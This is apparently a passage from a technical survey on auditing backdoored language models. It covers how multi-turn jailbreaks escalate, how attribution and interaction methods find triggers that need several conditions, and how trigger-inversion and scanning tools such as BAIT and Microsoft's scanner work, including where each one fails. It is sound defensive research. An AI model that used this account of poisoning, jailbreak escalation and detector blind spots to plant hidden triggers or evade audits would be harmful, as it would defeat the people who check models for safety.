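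Further safety training on 20,000 ordinary conversations reduced the 93% only to 71%. Hao and colleagues suggest that this training had little effect because the poisoned training set already contained similar data, so the model had little left to learn. The ordinary conversations also probably contained few or no complete triggers, so training on them would rarely, if ever, have penalized the hidden behavior directly.

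A topic trigger combines both problems in this section because each topic is a necessary condition, but the words that express it are largely interchangeable. Leave-one-out on single tokens could therefore give every word of the earlier message a score near zero, even though the message as a whole was necessary.

### Why scoring the last turn misleads

Attribution tools often treat the latest message as the input and everything before it as fixed context. This gives the wrong explanation for Hao and colleagues' backdoor. The tool never masks the earlier topic, and masking the last message removes the entire harmful answer, so the tool attributes the answer entirely to the words of the last message. An auditor would conclude that the model answers this harmful question whenever someone asks it, but the model nearly always refuses when the question is asked without the earlier topic.

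Adding the earlier turns to the scored input corrects this. If masking the earlier topic left Vicuna with its usual response to a single topic, the rate of harmful answers would fall from 93% to about 4%, so the earlier topic would have a leave-one-out score of about 89 percentage points. The Shapley value would split the credit almost equally between the two topics.

### Multi-turn jailbreaks

A multi-turn jailbreak leads a model over several messages to give an answer it would refuse to give if asked directly. The conversation typically starts with harmless questions and moves toward the forbidden subject. No one has trained a trigger into the model, so it is unclear whether the earlier turns work as a conjunction, a threshold or a gradual drift.

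An analyst would see the difference by removing some of the earlier turns. Suppose four exchanges, each a user message and the model's reply, precede the final request. The table gives the chance of a harmful answer for a strict conjunction, for a threshold of three exchanges, and for a drift in which the logit of the harmful answer starts at −6 and rises by 2 with each exchange.

| Earlier exchanges kept | Conjunction | Threshold (any three) | Drift |
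|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 88% |
| 3 | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 12% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0.2% |

Under the threshold, removing any one exchange changes nothing, so leave-one-out marks only the final request, as in the example with three cues. Under the drift, removing one exchange lowers the rate by 38 percentage points, and the four drops add up to 152 points although the total rate is only 88%. In logits, each exchange contributes 2 and the exchanges don't interact, even though the drops in percentage points look like a partial conjunction.

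Evidence from models' activations fits a gradual change better than a strict conjunction. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025), Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues found that during an escalating jailbreak, safety-trained models often represented their own harmful responses as more benign than harmful, especially as the number of turns increased. This helps explain why defenses built for single messages work poorly against such conversations.

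A gradual change in activations can lead to a sudden change in the model's answer once the activations cross some boundary. A gradual change also doesn't show which turns were necessary. A long conversation might contain two exchanges that caused most of the change in the answer and several that had no effect. Which turns are necessary may also differ between jailbreaks, since some build up a fictional setting piece by piece while others depend on one early concession.

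### Masking whole exchanges

Masking whole exchanges can address this question with a manageable number of runs. A conversation may have thousands of tokens but only ten exchanges, which form 1,024 combinations. If the value function is the logit-scaled probability of the original harmful answer, one run per combination is enough to calculate every Shapley value and interaction exactly. The analyst could then score individual words within the exchanges that matter.

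The analyst should mask each user message together with the model's reply, because the reply usually repeats the substance of the message and would keep the same cue in the context.

Replacing an exchange with a neutral one is also better than deleting it, because deletion changes the distance between the remaining turns. On Mistral with 5% poisoning, Tong and colleagues' rare-string trigger worked 99% of the time in consecutive messages but only 68% with another message in between. Deleting an irrelevant message could therefore make the behavior more common, and the message would look as if it had been suppressing the backdoor.

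Later replies are harder to handle because they may depend on earlier exchanges. Suppose the model wrote a questionable paragraph in its third reply, and the user's final request is to expand it. If the analyst masks the first exchange but keeps the third reply, the first exchange may appear irrelevant because the paragraph is still there. But without the first exchange, the model might have refused to write the paragraph. To measure this indirect effect, the analyst has to regenerate all the later replies.

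Keeping the model's original replies and generating new ones can give different rules for the same jailbreak. One incriminating paragraph might be enough if the analyst keeps the original replies, but every step might be necessary to get the model to write that paragraph again. Generating new replies also requires several samples for each combination, and a later message such as "expand the third paragraph" may no longer refer to anything.

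## Methods that score combinations of features

A conversation of ten exchanges has 1,024 combinations, so an analyst can run the model on all of them. A prompt of 300 tokens has about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Methods for long prompts therefore either score only small groups of features or assume that only a few groups matter.

### From pairs to larger groups

For two features, the interaction defined earlier is a second difference, meaning the effect of one feature when the other is present minus its effect when the other is absent. It is 1 for an AND, −1 for an OR and 0 for a sum.

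The Möbius coefficient, or Harsanyi dividend, extends this to a group $S$ of any size:

$$m(S)=\sum_{L\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|L|}\,v(L)$$

A group's coefficient is what remains of its value after subtracting the coefficients of all its smaller subgroups. The coefficients of all the groups in a prompt add up to the model's output. A *k*-word AND has a single nonzero coefficient, a 1 on the full set of words, so the coefficients show exactly which words make up a conjunctive trigger.

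An OR needs many more coefficients than an AND. Every group of its words gets a coefficient of 1 or −1, so an OR of five words has 31 coefficients. Some researchers therefore use separate AND and OR terms. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) does this with the log-odds of the correct token as the value function. According to *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026), studies of this kind typically extract only 50 to 150 interactions per prompt.

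The Möbius coefficient of a group of features depends only on prompts in which everything outside the group is masked. If a backdoor needs two trigger words and a request, the pair of trigger words therefore gets a coefficient of 0, and the group of all three gets 1.

### How the indices divide larger effects

Nobody can read a list of all possible groups, so most interaction indices stop at a chosen group size and divide the effects of larger groups among the smaller ones. They do this in different ways:

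- The Shapley interaction index averages a group's interaction over different selections of the other features. A larger group $T$ contributes $m(T)/(|T|-|S|+1)$ to each subgroup $S$.
- Shapley-Taylor leaves the Möbius coefficients below the maximum size unchanged. It divides each larger effect equally among the subgroups of the maximum size.
- Faith-Shap chooses the scores that best predict the model's output on masked prompts, using the same weights as the regression form of Shapley values.

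The table applies them to three features, with combinations limited to pairs. In the last three columns, the first number is each feature's score and the second is each pair's score.

| Rule | Möbius (single, pair, triple) | Shapley interaction | Shapley-Taylor | Faith-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0, 0, 1 | ⅓, ½ | 0, ⅓ | −⅙, ½ |
| OR | 1, −1, 1 | ⅓, −½ | 1, −⅔ | ⅚, −½ |
| Sum | ⅓, 0, 0 | ⅓, 0 | ⅓, 0 | ⅓, 0 |
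| Any two of three | 0, 1, −2 | ⅓, 0 | 0, ⅓ | ⅓, 0 |

Pair scores distinguish AND, OR and a sum from one another, but they can fail to distinguish the threshold in the last row from the others. The Shapley interaction index and Faith-Shap give the threshold the same scores as a sum, and Shapley-Taylor gives it the same scores as an AND. An analyst has to score the triple as well to tell these cases apart. Faith-Shap gives each word of an AND a score of −⅙ to offset the three pair scores, which add up to 1.5 when the total should be 1. The negative score doesn't mean that the word suppresses the behavior.

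Two other methods look only at pairs. Integrated Hessians, which Sarpong and Commey describe as a continuous counterpart of Shapley-Taylor, applies integrated gradients twice:

$$\Gamma_{ij}=(x_i-x_i')(x_j-x_j')\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\,\frac{\partial^2 f\big(x'+\alpha\beta(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\,d\alpha\,d\beta$$

For two words, $\Gamma_{12}$ is ¼ under AND, −¼ under OR and 0 under an average, so it distinguishes three cases that have the same scores under ordinary integrated gradients. Computing it requires access to the model's weights. The network must also be smooth, because the second derivatives of a piecewise-linear network are zero almost everywhere.

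Archipelago, published by Tsang and colleagues in 2020, calculates each pair's second difference twice, once with the rest of the prompt present and once with it masked. For two words of a three-word AND, the results are 1 and 0. For the any-two rule, they are −1 and 1, which would cancel in a plain average. Archipelago squares them before averaging, so it detects the pair but loses the sign. It then merges overlapping pairs into larger groups, so all the words of a long AND would end up in one group. A 300-token prompt has 44,850 pairs, so the method needs about 90,000 model runs.

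### Why exact calculation stops near 20 features

Computing exact Shapley interactions requires the model's output for every combination of features, which takes about a million runs for 20 features and 34 million for 25. In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) ran every combination only for cases with at most 25 features. Calculating the interactions from these outputs also takes more operations as the number of features grows. *TT-FSI* (2026) reports that calculating Faith-Shap directly for $d$ features and groups of up to $\ell$ features takes on the order of $d^{\ell}\cdot 2^{d}$ operations.

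Sampling reduces the number of runs, but there may still be too many groups to score. A prompt with 100 features has 4,950 pairs and 75 million groups of five, and a regression that includes them all needs a weight for each. Estimating each group directly from random samples avoids the regression but is noisy. For one common estimator of Shapley interactions, Thies and colleagues prove an upper bound on the variance that is proportional to $n^{|S|-1}$ divided by the number of samples, where $n$ is the number of features and $|S|$ is the size of the group. With 100 features, the numerator is 100 for a pair and 100 million for a group of five.

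### SPEX

SPEX avoids listing every group of features by assuming that only a few groups have a large effect and that those groups are small. Kang and colleagues tested it on inputs with more than 1,000 features. SPEX works in four steps.

**A sparse Fourier form.** Let $u_i$ be 1 if feature $i$ is kept and −1 if it is masked. Any value function can then be written as

$$v=\sum_{T}F(T)\prod_{i\in T}u_i$$

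Each term depends only on whether the number of masked features in the group $T$ is even or odd. SPEX looks for the few coefficients $F(T)$ that are large. The Möbius form would describe an AND more compactly, but it is sensitive to noise. The Möbius coefficient for five words adds and subtracts 32 outputs, so independent errors of equal size would make it almost six times as noisy as a single output. A Fourier coefficient is an average, so such errors tend to cancel.

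*Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) presents the Möbius form more favorably, citing a sparse Möbius transform whose complexity for $K$ important groups grows only as $nK\log n$. But Kang and colleagues report that an algorithm of this kind failed in practice because it amplified noise.

**Designed masks.** SPEX chooses its masks as if each feature were wired to a random selection of eight switches. Flipping any one of a feature's switches changes the feature from kept to masked, or back. SPEX runs the model on all 256 settings of the switches. A Fourier transform of the results sorts the unknown coefficients into 256 bins, each containing the sum of the coefficients that these masks can't separate. Because few coefficients are large, many bins contain only one large coefficient. SPEX does this with three different random wirings.

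**Decoding.** A bin gives the size of a coefficient but not the group it belongs to. To identify the group, SPEX repeats the 256 runs with certain features flipped. The coefficient changes sign if its group contains an odd number of the flipped features, so the pattern of signs over many repeats identifies the group. SPEX chooses the flips from a BCH code, an error-correcting code, so this works even if noise has reversed a few signs. SPEX then subtracts the coefficient from the other bins that contain it. This can leave a single large coefficient in a bin that had two, and the process repeats.

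The recovered coefficients form a surrogate, a short formula that predicts the model's output for any mask. The analyst can convert this formula into Shapley values, Möbius coefficients or any of the indices above without running the model again.

For 93 to 215 features, the largest setting uses 41 versions of each set of masks, or 41 × 256 × 3 = 31,488 runs. The number of runs rises slowly with length, reaching 43,008 for prompts of 974 to 1,992 features. SPEX is wasteful on short prompts. For 14 features, it uses 21,504 runs, while testing every combination would take only 16,384.

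Kang and colleagues compared the faithfulness ($R^2$) of methods on a small sentiment classifier and on Llama-3.2-3B, which answered questions from articles (HotpotQA) or paragraphs (DROP). The last column gives the best result from an interaction index that lists every group up to a certain size.

| Task and number of features | SPEX | LIME | Best listed index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
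| Sentiment, 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Sentiment, 128–255 words | 0.82 | 0.63 | Too costly |
| Sentiment, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | Too costly |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 sentences | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | Too costly |
| DROP, 256–511 words | 0.48 | 0.43 | Too costly |

SPEX beats LIME in every row, but by only 0.05 in the last one. Where the listed indices are feasible to compute, they do about as well as SPEX, so its main advantage is that it still works on long prompts. SHAP often scored below zero, which is worse than always guessing the average output. The test is slightly unfair to SHAP, because Shapley values are meant to divide up the output on the full prompt rather than to predict outputs on masked ones.

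In one HotpotQA example with 128 sentences, human annotators had marked three as necessary for the answer. SPEX identified those three as the most important three-way interaction. Of these tests, this is probably the closest to finding a trigger that needs several conditions at once in a long prompt, although a person could have found the correct combination by reading.

### ProxySPEX and ProxySHAP

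Tens of thousands of runs take a lot of compute on a large model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same faithfulness with about a tenth as many. On each run, it masks each feature at random with probability one half and records the model's output. It then trains gradient-boosted trees to predict the output from the mask. These are a series of decision trees that each correct the errors of the previous ones. Analyzing the trees takes little compute, and an exact procedure extracts their Fourier coefficients. ProxySPEX keeps the largest coefficients, around 200 in the main examples, and can re-estimate them from the same data.

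Decision trees are suited to this if the interactions are hierarchical, meaning that an important group's subgroups also tend to be important. Butler and colleagues tested for this hierarchy by running SPEX on 20 samples from sentiment and image-captioning tasks until $R^2$ exceeded 0.9. If "never", "fails" and "impress" formed an important group, for example, they counted how many of the three pairs inside it were also among the largest coefficients. For groups of all sizes, the average share of subgroups that were was above 80%.

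For $n$ features, the tests used between $2n\log_2 n$ and $8n\log_2 n$ masks. The upper limit is about 5,300 masks for 100 features and 19,700 for 300. The baselines were SPEX and LASSO, the additive regression that Cohen-Wang and colleagues use. ProxySPEX was on average about 15% to 25% more faithful than LASSO, whose faithfulness stopped improving as the number of masks grew. Given the same number of masks, SPEX was competitive with LASSO only near the upper limit. Because the trees take time to train, ProxySPEX reduced total running time by less than it reduced the number of model runs. It ran about three times as fast as SPEX on a small sentiment classifier and five times as fast on the larger captioning model.

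ProxySHAP, which Thies and colleagues introduced in May 2026, also starts by fitting trees. It computes Shapley interactions and several related indices directly from the trees, which is much faster for deep trees than going through Fourier coefficients. It can also estimate the trees' remaining error and correct for it. In tests on 54 datasets, its errors were lower, often by orders of magnitude, than those of ProxySPEX and KernelSHAP-IQ, a regression method for interactions.

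The correction is less useful for long triggers because of the variance problem described above. Thies and colleagues recommend it for fewer than 30 features, or when the number of samples is much larger than $n^{k-1}$, where $n$ is the number of features and $k$ is the largest group size. For groups of up to five among 100 features, the second condition requires far more than 100 million samples. An analyst with a longer prompt would have to rely on the trees alone.

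### What happens with a long AND

The $R^2$ limit of additive scores comes from the Fourier expansion of a *k*-word AND. This expansion has one coefficient for each subset of the words, and all $2^k$ coefficients have size $2^{-k}$, so the hierarchy assumption holds perfectly. Each word also has a small average effect on its own, which a decision tree can use to choose its first split. Among the masks that keep the first word, the effects of the other words double, which makes the next split easier.

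Sparsity is a bigger problem. An AND of five words has 32 coefficients, but an AND of ten has 1,024, each about a thousandth of the full effect. If ProxySPEX kept 200 of them, the surrogate could reproduce at most about 20% of the variation in the output. SPEX has a similar limit because of its error-correcting code. At the setting Kang and colleagues used, basic decoding is guaranteed only if the size of the group plus the number of wrong signs is at most five. Decoding a five-word group is therefore guaranteed only if every sign is correct, although a more elaborate decoder can sometimes do better. Groups of up to five words account for 62% of the variation in a ten-word AND.

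Parity is the opposite case, though a parity trigger would be unusual. Suppose a behavior appears only when an odd number of five particular words are present. The whole rule is one large coefficient on the group of five, plus a constant, which suits SPEX very well. But no smaller group has any effect on average. Splitting on one word, or even on four, doesn't improve a decision tree's predictions, so the right words score no better than any others. Butler and colleagues confirmed in a simulation with ten random groups of five features that boosted trees do poorly when the subgroups have no effect.

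### How many masks keep the whole trigger

A surrogate can learn the full effect of an AND only if some of the masked prompts still contain the whole trigger. If each word has a one-half chance of staying, a trigger of $k$ words remains whole in an expected $2^{-k}$ of the masked prompts. The table shows the expected number among 20,000 masks, roughly ProxySPEX's largest budget for a 300-token prompt. The last two columns extend the $R^2$ limit of additive scores to surrogates that include pairs or groups of up to five.

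| Conditions ($k$) | Masks with the whole trigger | Best $R^2$ with pairs | Best $R^2$ with groups of up to five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 625 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| 15 | 0.6 | 0.004 | 0.15 |

With five conditions, there is plenty of data. With ten conditions, 20 successful masks would still be enough to identify a strict AND by hand, because the analyst could list the words that all 20 kept. A given irrelevant word has only a one-in-a-million chance of being on that list. With 15 conditions, there is a 54% chance that no mask contains the whole trigger, and the data then look the same as data from a prompt with no trigger. SPEX's designed masks have the same problem because they also keep about half the features on average.

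One solution is to use more masks that hide only a few words. By default, ProxySHAP first chooses how many features to keep, with every number about equally likely, as LIME does for text. About $1/(k+1)$ of the masks then keep the whole trigger, where $k$ is the number of conditions in it. For 15 conditions, that is 1,250 out of 20,000 masks.

Another option is to mask whole phrases instead of single tokens. Suppose a trigger consists of three phrases of five tokens each. Treating each phrase as one feature lowers $k$ from 15 to 3, so one mask in eight keeps the whole trigger. It also reduces the number of features in the prompt. Dividing 300 tokens into 60 phrases lowers ProxySPEX's largest budget from about 19,700 runs to 2,800, and about 350 of those runs would contain the whole trigger.

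The division into phrases has to match the trigger reasonably well. If two separate conditions fall into the same phrase, the analysis treats them as one and can't show that both are necessary. The analyst can check for this afterwards by splitting the important phrases into words and repeating the analysis on only those words. Working from large pieces to small ones is an established approach in attribution, and some methods that Kang and colleagues cite go from paragraphs to sentences to words.

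### A test with planted rules

The published tests of SPEX, ProxySPEX and ProxySHAP use ordinary tasks rather than backdoored models. The nearest thing to a test on a trigger is *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026), which covers simpler interaction scores. The models in this study return probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. They were instructed to classify a routine medical note as needing immediate care if it contained certain code words. The study includes rules that required both of two words, either of two, or any of three.

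The single-word scores were mostly consistent with the small examples. Leave-one-out ranked the two AND words at the top in all 26 cases, but under the OR rules only 71% and 64% of its top-ranked words were code words. Shapley values found all the code words under every rule but couldn't distinguish AND from OR.

Delaunay then selected the highest-scoring words, up to six, and calculated interactions from all their combinations, which took at most 64 runs. The table shows how often each method found the right pairs with the right sign, positive for AND and negative for OR.

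| Rule | Shapley interaction, probabilities | Shapley interaction, logits | Second difference in the full context, logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both of two | 100% | 92% | 92% |
| Either of two | 82% | 100% | 89% |
| Any of three | 57% | 89% | 4% |

The 4% arises because the behavior appears whenever the third code word is present, regardless of the other two, so the second difference for those two is 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0. The Shapley interaction index also includes contexts without the third word, where the redundancy is visible.

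Using logits helped with the OR rules. Delaunay attributes this to saturation, since one code word already pushes the probability close to 1. Logits could have hidden the AND, as in the example of two words that each add 7 to a logit, but it usually remained visible here. An analyst can calculate scores from both logits and probabilities using the same runs, so there is little reason to choose only one.

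These results are encouraging for short triggers, but the rules were in the prompt instead of the weights, and the analysis included only cases where the model followed them. A trained backdoor may respond partly to incomplete triggers, which would make the interactions less clear. The longest AND had two words, so the test doesn't show how well the method would work on a trigger with five or ten words. The test also covered only AND and OR, so getting the sign of the interaction right was enough to identify the rule.

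### When interaction scores are worth the cost

For a strict AND, an auditor may not need SPEX. If a 300-token prompt contains a five-word trigger, leave-one-out identifies the trigger words in 301 runs. Another 32 runs cover every combination of those words, which is enough to compute all their Möbius coefficients with the rest of the prompt left in place. The total is about 1% of the runs SPEX uses at its largest setting.

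Interaction methods are more useful when leave-one-out misses part of the rule. In the example of one request and three interchangeable deployment cues, leave-one-out marks only the request. The Shapley interaction index gives ⅓ to the request paired with each cue, which shows that they work together, and −⅙ to each pair of cues, which shows that the cues can replace each other. Negative interactions also showed that one condition had come to dominate in the picture-and-word triggers that Wang and colleagues studied.

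These methods require a prompt that sets off the behavior. On a clean prompt, a strict AND gives interaction scores of zero for the same reason it gives marginal scores of zero, and more runs or larger groups would not change that. Interaction scores can explain a known trigger, but an auditor with only clean prompts needs another way to find one.

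## Methods that reconstruct a trigger from the model

An auditor who has only clean prompts can try to construct one that contains the trigger. Trigger inversion does this by searching for a single addition that produces the same suspicious behavior on many clean inputs. Researchers developed it for image classifiers, and it is much harder to apply to text.

### From images to text

The best-known early version is Neural Cleanse, from 2019. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) goes through its steps. For each label $y$, Neural Cleanse finds the smallest patch that makes the classifier give that label to images of every other class:

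$$\min_{m,\,p}\;\sum_x \text{loss}\big(f((1-m)\,x+m\,p),\,y\big)+\lambda\,\|m\|_1$$

Here $p$ is a pattern of pixels, the mask $m$ sets how strongly the pattern covers each part of the image $x$, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty on large masks. Making a classifier label a cat as a truck normally takes a large patch. A planted trigger can change the label with a small one, so the patch for the planted label should be much smaller than the others, and Neural Cleanse flags a label whose patch is an outlier in size. The auditor needs the model and some clean images but doesn't have to know the planted label, because there are few enough labels to try them all.

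The search can fail even on simple triggers. According to *Pick your Poison* (2023), it sometimes gets stuck and misses the kind of patch it was designed to find. For one set of small photos, the reconstructed "trigger" looked like an airplane, and the model answered "airplane". *DF-LoGiT* (2026) tested Neural Cleanse on a backdoor that needs two of three conditions. With patches limited to a realistic size, Neural Cleanse flagged the wrong label. Its patch for that label worked on 0.03% of images, and its patch for the backdoor's true target label worked on 0.00%.

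In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) review a US intelligence agency's research program on backdoors. They call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the program's competitions, but consider traditional detection computationally infeasible for large language models because there are too many possible inputs.

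### Why a strict AND is hard to search for

Gradient-guided token search tries to reconstruct a trigger by replacing whole tokens, because tokens can't be adjusted gradually the way pixels can. It starts with filler tokens and a suspected output, then uses the gradient to estimate which replacements would make that output more likely. It runs the model on some of the promising replacements, keeps the best, and repeats.

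This search works if each correct token helps a little. If the trigger is a strict AND and two tokens are missing, every gradient is zero and no single replacement changes the output. All the candidates tie, so the search keeps a correct token only by chance.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, searching separately for two trigger words takes about 100,000 trials if each has a visible effect on its own. If the effect appears only when both are present, a joint search takes 2.5 billion trials. At 1,000 trials a second, the separate search takes less than two minutes and the joint search takes 29 days. A joint search for three words would take almost 4,000 years.

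Some methods replace the choice of one token with a weighted mixture of all of them, so the gradient is no longer exactly zero. But in an even mixture, each correct token has a weight of only 1/50,000. If the output followed the product formula, the gradient for one correct token would be 0.00002 with two conditions and 0.0000000004 with three. The effects of ordinary words would easily hide gradients this small.

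*Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) recommends excluding from the search ordinary words that push a classifier toward a class without any backdoor. For example, "magnificent" pushes a sentiment classifier toward "positive". A search based on single-word effects would otherwise rank "magnificent" above both words of a strict two-word trigger.

The figure of 2.5 billion assumes that each trial tests one pair. A pure AND still works when the prompt contains other words, so an auditor could test many pairs at once. Dividing the vocabulary into 100 blocks of 500 words gives 4,950 pairs of blocks. One prompt for each pair of blocks would cover every pair of words, and testing both orders would take 9,900 runs. Trained triggers are often harder to find this way. The two-word name in Sivapiromrat and colleagues' experiment lost its joint effect when 20 tokens separated the words. A list of 1,000 unrelated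 words might also disrupt the model's answer.

Longer phrases seem harder to reconstruct in practice. *CSO-LLM* (2026) compared inversion methods on language models used as classifiers. Several older methods recovered a one-token trigger in some setups, but they trailed the paper's new method by more on a three-token phrase. The comparison used only two triggers, and neither has conditions in separate places.

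### Reconstructing the output instead

BAIT, a method from 2025, avoids searching for the trigger by reconstructing the backdoor's output. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) describes how it works. A model that has learned to write a fixed sentence whenever it sees the trigger tends to complete that sentence when given the sentence's first token, even without the trigger. BAIT therefore tries every token in the vocabulary as the start of an answer to various clean prompts. After most tokens, the continuation depends on the prompt. If the model strongly favors the same continuation across the prompts, BAIT treats it as a possible planted output.

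The number of trials BAIT needs depends on vocabulary size, not on the number of trigger conditions. With 50,000 tokens and 20 clean prompts, it would start from a million token-prompt combinations whether the trigger had one condition or ten. However, the auditor learns only what the model was trained to write, not what triggers it.

*ICLScan*, also from 2025, needs only ordinary query access to the model. The auditor puts examples of a dummy backdoor in the prompt and measures how readily the model adopts it, because models that already have a backdoor are more susceptible. The auditor has to know what behavior to look for, and again doesn't learn the trigger.

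*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports that BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98 on 153 models in its original tests, compared with about 0.61 for earlier methods. (The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one.) Neither BAIT nor ICLScan has to find a trigger's conditions, so a conjunctive trigger should not in itself be harder for them than a single-word trigger.

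BAIT also assumes that the planted output is fixed, as Bullwinkel and colleagues point out. It therefore doesn't suit a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code, because the code differs from one request to the next.

### Microsoft's scanner

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built at Microsoft reconstructs triggers in four steps. It relies on the tendency of language models to memorize training data, including the poisoned examples.

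To get the model to leak training data, the scanner gives it only the text that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue. It does this with 510 sampling settings. In models trained to repeat a fixed sentence, between 54% and 95% of the outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model family.

To find recurring strings, the method groups similar outputs, keeps character sequences that appear in at least a third of the outputs in a group, and joins the ones that overlap. Only strings from the largest group go on to the next step.

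**Score the candidates.** It cuts these strings into pieces of two, five and ten tokens, puts each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts, and calculates

$$L=0.2\,L_{\text{attention}}+0.6\,L_{\text{entropy}}+0.2\,L_{\text{divergence}}$$

A low total suggests that the candidate is a trigger. The attention term measures how much the rest of the prompt attends to the candidate. This is low for a real trigger because trigger tokens attend mainly to one another. The entropy term measures the uncertainty in the model's prediction of what comes next. The divergence term measures how probable the model's normal answer remains after the candidate is added. The ten candidates with the lowest totals go on to the final step.

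To classify the model, the scanner adds each candidate trigger to 24 simple questions with different answers. It flags the model if the responses become much more alike.

This detected 36 of 41 backdoored models and flagged none of 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 20%. In three of the five failures, the top candidate was a piece of the planted sentence, which the model had also memorized. In the other two, the trigger was missing from the recurring strings.

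Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt stated a particular year. For these, the scanner flagged a model if a candidate trigger at least doubled the share of the model's code that had vulnerabilities, and it detected five of the six. Four of the reconstructed triggers contained most or all of the real one, and the fifth was an unrelated code fragment that had a similar effect.

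The table compares detection rates on the four main families of fixed-output models.

| Model family (number of backdoored models) | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-270m (6) | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B (6) | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini (12) | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (12) | 77% | 42% | 83% |

ICLScan did poorly even though the researchers gave it the exact planted sentence. BAIT did nearly as well as Microsoft's scanner on the two larger models, but it needed another language model to judge which reconstructed outputs looked suspicious. BAIT's rates correspond to fractions of 7 and 13 models instead of 6 and 12, so the comparison may not use exactly the same models.

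The scanner doesn't assemble the trigger token by token, so the flat surface is not a problem for it. A 50,000-token vocabulary allows about 3 × 10²³ five-token strings, but the leaked text contains the right one in full. This works only if the whole trigger fits into one short piece. Huang and colleagues' two adverbs are in different parts of the prompt, and neither has any effect alone. The scanner would probably extract them as separate strings and test them one at a time, so it would miss the trigger. An auditor could extend the scanner to test pairs, since even 1,000 candidates make only about 500,000 pairs. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried only triggers that are a single continuous string.

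Memorization may also be weaker in other backdoored models. In Microsoft's tests, about half of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues sampled 512 free continuations from a model for which that share was only about 5%, and one continuation was related to the backdoor. However, that model's trigger was obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter rather than a fixed string, and they tested only the scanner's premise.

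Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that their study focuses on fixed triggers and leaves out those that depend on context. The scanner's search requires the model's weights but no knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behavior. The final step is less general because it used a different test for each of the two behaviors. A model that subtly changed its advice, for example, would need its own test.

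### Triggers defined by meaning

Signs of deployment can take many forms, so a trigger based on them may have no fixed string to recover. andrq, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, a project in the MATS research training program, tried to find the concept behind a trigger. They assumed that the auditor knows the backdoor behavior but not what triggers it.

Their simplest method uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into a large number of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of these features correspond to recognizable concepts. The researchers ran ordinary prompts with the planted response filled in and calculated

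$$s_j=d_j\cdot\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x\in P}\nabla_h\,\text{loss}(x)$$

Here $P$ is the set of prompts, $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, and the gradient measures how the loss on the planted response changes with the activations $h$. A feature with a large score strongly affects how likely that response is. The score is still marginal, but it applies to concepts inside the model instead of tokens in the prompt. A more elaborate method optimizes a combination of features to make the model give the planted response, with a penalty that keeps the combination small.

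One test model had a trigger that required a prompt to involve both fruit and snow sports. The model gave its planted response to 96% of such prompts and 1% of others. On prompts with neither topic, the simple method found snow-related features but no fruit features. When the researchers switched to prompts about snow, it found fruit features. With a strict AND, the gradient for both topics would have been zero on the prompts with neither, so the model must have had some internal sensitivity to snow alone. The optimization method found both topics in one step because it can change several features together.

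In a blind test, one researcher designed a trigger and another had to find it knowing only the response. The trigger combined astrology with prophetic language. The optimization method produced a short list of features, and the second researcher identified both conditions by testing prompts with different combinations of those features.

The researchers note that these were easy cases. The fruit-and-snow model's response mentions both fruit and snow, and those mentions alone could have produced the features. The evidence is slightly stronger for a simpler model with a fruit trigger, because the simple method still found fruit when the response was only "I won't answer". In another model, whose response was unrelated to its trigger, the researchers found prompts that produced the response, but not through the intended concept.

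Both methods failed in more realistic settings. One model had learned from synthetic documents that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. Neither method traced a warning about bananas back to peanuts. The optimization method made the model give the warning, but the features it used had no clear connection to the cause. An auditor could therefore reproduce a behavior this way without learning what normally triggers it.

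### Training a model to state its trigger

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, use the backdoored model itself to propose triggers. They ask it to guess its own trigger, add each guess to ten prompts, and reward guesses that produce the hidden behavior:

$$R=\tfrac12\,R_{\text{success}}\,(1+R_{\text{length}})$$

$R_{\text{success}}$ is the share of prompts on which the guess works, and $R_{\text{length}}$ is higher for short guesses. A guess that never works gets no reward, even if it is short.

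The reward started near zero for all five models, then jumped to a high level in four of them. It rose more gradually in the model trained to write insecure code, because many ordinary phrases also made its code less secure and so earned some reward for the training to learn from. Training raised the average overlap between the proposed and true triggers from at most 0.008 to between 0.54 and 1.00.

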